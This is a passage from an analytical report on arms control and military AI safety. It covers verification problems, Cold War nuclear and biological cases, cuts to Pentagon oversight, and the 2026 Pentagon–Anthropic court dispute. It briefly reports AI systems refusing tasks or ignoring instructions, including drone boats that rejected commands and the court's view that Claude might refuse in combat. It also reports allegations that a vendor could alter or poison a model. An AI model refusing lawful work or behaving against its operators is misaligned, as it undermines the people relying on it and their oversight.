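| **Hard to distinguish** | Limits possible with close inspection (6 cases), such as nuclear technology | "Dead zone" (5 cases), such as cyber weapons, and drones since 2006 |

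In June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, but they were making little progress in parallel talks on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Close inspection would also have exposed satellites on which each country's armed forces had come to depend.

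Vaynman and Volpe also use the classification to offer a different explanation of SALT I. They argue that long-range missiles had become easier to tell from civilian space rockets because the superpowers moved the missiles into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. They say this change was independent of the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman credit.

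The pattern fits the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the categories themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended, and the most promising category contains only two cases. They count the Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement in the dead zone, as support for the theory because nobody could verify compliance. That is a generous way to treat an exception, although the convention's later history helps to justify it.

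An autonomous drone seems to belong in the dead zone, though much depends on what an agreement would limit. States might count large armed aircraft and cap their number, since these look different from delivery drones. They could not verify a ban on autonomy this way, because two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to approve a strike, and an operator could presumably switch between the modes in moments. An inspector would need to examine the software, and might then learn how to fool it.

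A general-purpose AI model is harder still to classify. The same model can summarise a contract or help to choose a target, and using it for the second task may require only a new prompt and access to military data. The Pentagon already offers chatbots to staff for everyday work, so an inspector who examined how the department uses a model could see much that had nothing to do with weapons. The developer would also worry that an inspection could expose its trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems to defeat controls on military AI, but this is a forecast and not one of their 29 cases. Their rules for selecting cases exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. Few states had tried to limit such technologies, and including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

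States could regulate conduct instead of possession, as the American and Soviet navies did in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. This approach suits a rule against attacking certain places better than a rule that requires human control. Outsiders can see an attack, just as other ships can see a dangerous manoeuvre, but they cannot see whether a person approved a drone's target.

### Airborne nuclear alert

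Most weapons are not limited by any agreement, so their safety depends on the armed forces that operate them. In the 1960s the US Strategic Air Command kept B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with nuclear weapons on board. Its commander, General Thomas Power, designed the programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. Bombers already in flight would survive a Soviet surprise attack on their bases. One also circled above the missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report an attack if the station went silent. The US had reason to keep running these hazardous flights only because a rival might strike with little warning.

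Officials had some warning of the hazard. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, President Eisenhower and his chief military adviser gave the British prime minister optimistic assurances about weapons safety. Lewis Strauss, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, soon objected that the assurances did not cover a new type of bomb with its nuclear core sealed inside. If the bomb's conventional explosive went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium.

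In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and one of its hydrogen bombs lay in the Mediterranean until divers recovered it. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, where its four weapons broke up and spread radioactive debris. The Department of Defense states that no accident involving American nuclear weapons has caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Luck played a part in that record. After a B-52 broke apart over North Carolina in 1961, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented an explosion, according to The Independent.

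The US Department of Defense ended airborne alert in 1968 and listed the accidents at Palomares and Thule, along with rising costs, among its reasons. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) explains that senior defence officials had been trying to end the flights for several years and that the Thule accident gave them the opportunity. The United States also had about a thousand land-based missiles by then, so it relied less on bombers to survive a first strike.

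Rivalry alone may not explain the programme. The officials who had earlier resisted it faced the same Soviet Union as Strategic Air Command and thought the flights unnecessary. The Soviet threat explains why someone proposed airborne alert, but a powerful command's attachment to its bombers may have done as much to keep the programme going. The flights could also have caused a false alarm, as Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). If the bomber over Thule had crashed into the warning station, the station's sudden silence might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

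The accidents soon became public despite official secrecy. The United States refused to confirm or deny where it kept nuclear weapons abroad, so Air Force press officers in Spain had to talk about "the thing that is not a bomb". But the debris lay on other countries' territory, and their governments could respond. Spain banned further flights over its land by nuclear-armed aircraft, and Denmark, which governed Greenland, insisted on prior consultation.

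### Helping a rival to be safe

Rivalry can also give a state a reason to make its opponent's weapons safer. A permissive action link is an electronic lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would learn of them. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had a selfish reason to help prevent one. Most formal race models assume a disaster that would harm all sides, and in this case the risk of one encouraged disclosure.

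Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether the United States shares nuclear safety technology with a rival depends on the type of technology as well as the degree of hostility. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. A complex safety system depends on practical knowledge that engineers gain by working together, so the two countries' experts need to meet and trust each other. American and Russian weapons scientists cooperated closely after the Cold War. But in the 1990s the Clinton administration withheld the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons from China, for fear of teaching it too much about American weapons, the *New York Times* reported in 2007.

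That refusal applies the transparency-security trade-off to safety. The trade-off also makes McNaughton's 1962 speech look less generous, since he revealed a principle rather than a design and gave up little of military value. His disclosure shows that rivals will share safety information when they lose little by it, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do when they would lose more. It is also hard to know how much the speech changed Soviet practice.

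More recent contacts with China suggest that competition can weaken cooperation. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme in which American and Chinese specialists worked from 2014 to 2020 on topics such as protection against nuclear terrorism. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, wrote in 2026 that strategic competition had "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security between the two governments. Unofficial meetings of experts continued, including one near Beijing in July 2026. The pandemic also halted most travel in 2020, so rivalry may not have been the only cause of the decline in cooperation.

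RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the nuclear locks as a precedent for AI, but warns that help with safety might also improve China's AI capabilities. It suggests that cooperation on risk-management procedures or incident reporting might be safer than technical work.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspection system. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

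Some of the evidence that rivalry drove this decision comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he recalled believing that the Americans had also kept a secret programme, although President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. He changed his mind only after he visited American sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, they were responding to a threat that did not exist, and inspections might have corrected the error two decades earlier.

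But a scientist's belief does not show why the leadership approved the programme. Soviet biologists also had a professional motive. Their country had fallen behind in genetics after Stalin backed the pseudoscientist Trofim Lysenko, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, used the promise of new weapons to win funding for molecular biology. Fear of the United States would have strengthened his case even if it was not his own motive.

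The programme is also an imperfect example of a promise broken under competitive pressure, because the Soviet government appears never to have intended to keep it. It is a clearer example of how little an unverified ban reveals about its signatories. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use similar equipment, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the dead zone.

Cheating also made accidents harder to learn from. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, since the truth would have exposed the programme. The programme continued for more than a decade, whereas the visible accident at Thule had helped American officials to end a dangerous practice.

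Governments did not add inspections even when the scale of the violation became known. The United States had kept its promise, but Coe and Vaynman cite a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that it opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, primarily to protect secrets in its own programme of defence against biological weapons.

### Where software differs

Arms control has worked best for objects that take time to build and are hard to hide. Anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it in minutes, so a limit on the number of copies would achieve little. An inspector who tested a drone's software could vouch only for the version installed that day. A scanner at a Soviet missile plant could distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s because their second stages were different sizes, but an AI model that selects targets may have no comparable outward sign.

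Software accidents are also easier to conceal or misread. Plutonium on a Spanish hillside could only have come from a bomb, but a strike on the wrong building could result from a model's error, an old map or a tired officer. The armed force responsible may not know which, and a foreign government is even less likely to find out. Public pressure, which helped to end airborne alert, would then be harder to build.

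AI safety technology may also be harder to share than nuclear locks. A lock keeps unauthorised people from using a bomb without making the bomb more powerful. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would make it safer but probably also more useful in war, so RAND's warning applies more strongly to AI.

Private companies develop many of the most capable AI models, which might make agreement easier than it was for earlier weapons. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose less risk at sites that civilian firms own and that play no part in national security. Inspectors could visit a purely commercial data centre without seeing a military secret, but that advantage shrinks as armed forces move their own work onto the same companies' computers.

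## Safety practice inside armed forces

The United States is the best case for testing whether rivalry weakens safety practice inside an armed force, because its auditors publish staff numbers and the Pentagon added safeguards and later removed them during the country's rivalry with China.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the developers have a plan for testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

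In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the reviewers want evidence instead of plans. Testers must have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews but not the legal review.

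Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews but must still be tested. The main exemption covers human-supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle alone. Such systems can still be dangerous. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which would probably qualify for the exemption, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

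Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person makes the final choice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software between sensor and strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would require a new definition.

Engineers who change a weapon's software must test it again to check that its safety features still work. That rule is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their release. The services routinely take three to six months or longer just to clear new software for their networks, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* by the naval officer Sean Courtney (2026).

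The directive's 2023 revision did little to tighten the rules. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart, a list of ethical principles and a working group to guide programmes through the reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. The department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the directive's core as unchanged.

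The Pentagon added more substantial safeguards elsewhere. An August 2022 action plan and a December 2023 instruction created a department-wide system for preventing and investigating harm to civilians. In 2024 the Pentagon's test office issued a manual on AI. According to Courtney, it requires government testers to use data separate from the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could pass by doing well on examples it had already seen.

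Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update Trump had ordered as pending in late July 2026. The Pentagon had not announced an update by early December, three months after his deadline, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

### Fewer testers and fewer civilian-harm staff

On 27 May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a deep cut to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 after years of embarrassing weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the American watchdog group POGO. The armed services run their own weapons tests. The office oversees those tests and reports to the secretary and Congress on whether the weapons work, so that the people who want a weapon are not the only ones who judge it.

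The order left the office with 30 civilian posts. Accounts differ on how many it had before. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives 126 authorised posts, but the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. An official quoted in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Depending on the starting figure, the office lost between 63 and 76 per cent of its civilians. It had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, though not evenly:

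| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years of little change. Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. POGO counts 99 removals, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle. The shorter list makes the staff cut look smaller than it was. On GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes for every civilian post before the order and nearly four in January 2026, but it would have had almost six if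 it had kept all 265.

Staff told GAO that they were overseeing more programmes than before, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. They had also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO found that the senior civilians in their office, whose posts Hegseth abolished, had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, as quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). But GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

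The oversight gap is widest in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for developing and fielding weapons. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Staff feared that the services would use the fast route to avoid tests that the law requires of ordinary programmes.

Hegseth justified the cut by saying that an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and his memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging".

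The evidence on civilian-harm offices is weaker. In March 2025 several American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close its civilian-harm policy office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had established in law. ProPublica reported in 2026 that, according to former staff, around 90 per cent of the work had ended and a ten-person team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had shrunk to one. Those figures come from interviews, whereas GAO assessed the reliability of the test office's staffing data. Hegseth's public argument was about lethality, and he told commanders in a September 2025 speech that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

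A third office, the Responsible AI Division, teaches staff how to apply the department's AI principles. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a GAO report published in October found that the division had filled only three of the ten posts authorised in 2023. GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The department has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common these gaps are. It also does not show a decline, because GAO did not ask officials the same questions in 2023.

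### What officials have waived

The public doesn't know what Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has waived. Courtney describes the board as reactive because it deals with obstacles case by case after they arise. It may have removed duplicate paperwork or excused a weapon from an important test. Outsiders can't tell which, so the board's existence shows only that officials have the power to waive rules.

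On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that shows more clearly how the department removes obstacles. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

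Much of this is sensible. A second review of an identical system may find nothing new, and delay is a risk for a base under drone attack. The official release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, also states that the memorandum does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. But a cautious official now has to defend a refusal, which may discourage refusals in doubtful cases. The memorandum's effect also depends heavily on who decides whether a software update counts as a material change.

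The department has also added at least one safeguard. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must record which models they use.

### What Congress has done

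Congress has pushed for stricter rules while supporting faster adoption. The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, required a team to develop standards for the performance, testing and ethical use of AI models across the department. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 would go further by writing the directive's review process into law, so that a secretary could no longer remove it by memorandum (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also require that operators be able to stop a weapon and take manual control.

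The bill would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. It would make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The shorter House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and leave more of the content to officials.

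None of these 2027 provisions is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from mid-November, reports that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July. A Senate vote to move towards debate failed the same month, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions will expire and the incoming Democratic majorities will start again.

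The executive branch can move faster than Congress. The Senate bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth had announced his own version, Autonomous Warfare Command, in September 2026. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not provide the legal basis. In a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the planners say that without new legislation Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has. They aim to have the command working by October 2027.

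### Whether rivalry explains the change

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the revised directive in January 2023. That August she announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. She kept the reviews even though she wanted the weapons quickly, and her department was also promoting an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI. This suggests that rivalry with China is not enough by itself to remove safeguards.

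Rivalry could still have contributed to the cut to the test office if officials came to see the threat as more urgent. Before the cut, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, and cheap drones were proving effective in the war in Ukraine. But the reasons Hegseth reportedly gave were redundancy, cost and speed, not China.

By January 2026 cyber had lost one post in ten and space about a third, while land warfare had lost nearly three-quarters. Cyber and space are two fields in which the United States worries most about China, so the cuts also do not fit the pattern that rivalry would predict, with the least oversight where China is closest. The first round of cuts was less selective and took 11 of the 14 space posts. The difference emerged when the office rebuilt, perhaps because its leaders thought a capable rival made testing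 in those fields more valuable. Staff numbers are a rough measure, however, and do not show which tests the office stopped watching.

Budget pressure cannot explain the size of the cut either. Lyskawa's *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (2026) reports that the department lost about 10 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025. The test office lost more than six times that share. The projected saving of $300 million is 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon later requested. Some shrinkage predated Trump's return. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that 22 of 40 parts of the department had planned civilian cuts in at least one fiscal year from 2023 to 2025.

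The change of government best fits the timing of the cuts, which began within months of Trump taking office. The cuts also extended to civilian protection, which competition with China does little to explain. Hegseth had already attacked military lawyers and restrictive rules of engagement in his 2024 book, *The War on Warriors*, drawing on his service in Iraq. In 2026, despite the same competition with China, a Republican-led congressional committee accepted stricter rules on autonomous weapons that Democrats had largely drafted.

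Rivalry is more visible in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which the department revised in April 2026 without telling the public. According to a new chapter quoted in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years, so work on it may have begun under Biden. The revised doctrine also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm.

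Rivalry with China therefore probably gave officials in both administrations a reason to hurry, while the change of government determined how many safeguards they gave up. This supports a weaker form of the safety claim, that competition makes cuts easier to justify. An administration that wanted to cut the test office for other reasons could have done so without the rivalry, though it might have met more resistance.

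### Whether lighter procedure finds faults sooner

Hegseth's best argument for taking more risk in development is that delay also leads to deaths. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. A soldier who waits three years for a perfect drone jammer has no protection in the meantime, and an early trial may reveal a fault that years of planning would miss. GAO has also recommended that the Pentagon test weapons in repeated rounds, involve testers from the start and keep asking users for feedback.

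That method needs someone to watch the early trials and record what went wrong. The services could shorten a test by dropping repeated paperwork, but removing an independent observer saves little time and does not reveal faults any sooner. The test office's staff warned of this loss when they told GAO that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, since soldiers can work around a weakness they know about. GAO's finding concerns a risk, and Defense News notes that GAO did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the reduced office had missed.

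The Navy's drone boat trials show that early testing can reveal faults but can also put people at risk. In a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled and another ran into it, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. He was rescued and declined medical treatment. A source told Reuters that both incidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

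The Wall Street Journal later reported another trial off California, in May 2025, in which more than a dozen drone boats running software by the defence company Anduril rejected their instructions and stopped. They were designed to stop when a fault occurred, but this left them motionless in the path of other vessels. Navy personnel warned of a possible loss of life. Anduril replied that it develops technology by testing often, failing and improving.

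Anduril has a point, because finding faults in trials lets engineers fix them before a war. The accident with the support boat is more troubling because it endangered a person whom better precautions might have protected. Hegseth's later orders for faster AI adoption cannot explain any of these failures. The cut to the test office came too late to affect most of the work, and the Navy was buying such boats under Replicator, which Hicks had launched with a deadline of August 2025. If haste contributed, it began when reviews were supposedly at their strictest. The number of successful trials is not public, so there is no way to calculate a failure rate from the accidents or tell whether it rose.

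### Human review in war

The most detailed allegations about how people review a machine's suggestions in combat come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

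The Israel Defense Forces denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would comply with international law and military orders.

Parts of both accounts could be true. A database that combines intelligence and ranks people might not count as "identifying" them if an officer makes the final decision. Officers under pressure to produce targets can also reduce a required independent examination to a glance. The officers described what they did, while the official reply mostly described what the rules required. Six anonymous officers may not be typical, but the army has not released the records that could settle the matter, such as how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one. The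 Senate bill's requirement to keep target-selection records would produce some of this evidence for American weapons.

Even if the officers are right, the case provides little evidence about the effect of strategic competition. Israel was fighting Hamas, and the officers described pressure from their own commanders for more targets after the attack of 7 October 2023, so wartime need is enough to explain the hurry.

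In June 2026 the Pentagon gave a similar assurance about its own forces, saying that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Bloomberg, reporting the statement, mentioned the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children and which the Pentagon was investigating, but did not say that AI chose the target. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated target data. If that is correct, a person in the loop did not prevent the error, because that person had the same bad information a machine would have had. Central Command had lost civilian-harm staff whose job included preventing such mistakes, but no public evidence shows that a larger team would have caught this one.

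### China, Ukraine and the missing cases

China cannot be tested in the same way because its armed forces do not publish their test staffing or waivers. The few reports of failures come from outsiders. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that, according to American intelligence, corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel and some silos with lids that did not open properly. If true, this was a serious safety failure in a field where China competes directly with the United States, but theft caused it. The claim also came from unnamed officials of a rival state, so it is weaker evidence than a GAO audit.

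Ukraine has simplified its approval procedures under far greater pressure. Brave1, a government agency founded in 2023, connects drone makers with military units, and since 2025 it has invited foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. Makers can learn within days that a drone does not work. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that drones that guide themselves through the last part of their flight hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones.

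This is the best evidence that competition can reward reliable weapons. But the hit rate measures only whether a drone reached the target its operator chose, not whether that choice was correct. Ukraine is also fighting an invasion, so its experience may not apply to a peacetime force that can wait months for a test result.

Secrecy distorts any comparison between these countries. The United States looks careless partly because its auditors, opposition senators and journalists find its failures. Within the United States, the public is more likely to learn of a collision at sea than of a targeting model that ranks the wrong person first, because the model's error is recorded only in a classified log. The public evidence therefore overstates the problems of open states and of machines that crash, and understates those of closed states and of advisory software. The American evidence may also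 become less complete, because the test office now watches 173 programmes, down from 265, and will probably report fewer faults even if the weapons are no better.

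## Company limits on military use

A usage restriction is a contractual or technical limit that a company places on what a customer may do with its AI model. Officials cannot remove a supplier's restrictions on their own, whereas they can cut an armed force's test office or waive its reviews. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove two usage restrictions from its dealings with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The dispute went to two courts, so much of the evidence is public.

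### Two restrictions and one demand

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target, decide it met the criteria for attack and launch the strike.

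Both restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required that wording in AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

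On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

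Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

### The best case for each side

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Language models can misjudge a situation or do something their users don't want, and the danger grows when nobody supervises them. A supplier's warning that its own product is unfit for a purpose deserves some attention, and Directive 3000.09 would require evidence of reliability before the Pentagon fielded such a weapon. The objection could stop applying as models improve.

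Better models would not resolve the objection to mass surveillance, because it concerned gaps in the law. Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, then use a model to combine them into profiles of millions of individuals. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this if every step were lawful, and a better model would make the profiling easier.

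The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of a software company, and if every supplier added its own exceptions, commanders would have to follow different private rules for each one. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting either prohibited use, saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the American radio station WFMD. By his account, the dispute was over who decides how the military uses AI rather than over any planned operation.

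Commanders also need tools they can depend on. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. An officer defending a base against missiles could hardly wait for an answer. Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool.

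These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. They do not justify making an unrelated agency, or a contractor's civilian business, stop using Claude. The democratic argument is also weaker than it seems for autonomous weapons, because the main American rule on them is a Pentagon directive. Apart from the general laws of war, "lawful" therefore largely means whatever the department currently allows itself to do.

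### Two designations and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. Section 4713, part of a 2018 act, gives federal agencies similar powers. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two powers were separate. Challenges under Section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so the company sued there as well as in California.

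On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is malice necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
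| No notice before the decision | Violated due process | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans blocked | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts stands |

Congress wrote Section 3252 to stop an adversary from sabotaging or subverting a national security system. Judge Lin held that it covers covert acts, not a company's open position in a contract negotiation. The government had also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

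The remaining question was trust. In a four-page memo, Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and she rejected a separate claim that Trump's order had exceeded his constitutional powers.

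The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of Section 4713, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Citing Anthropic's later petition, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling. Under that reading, the company's motives do not matter. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so Claude might refuse one in combat even if nobody at the company intervened.

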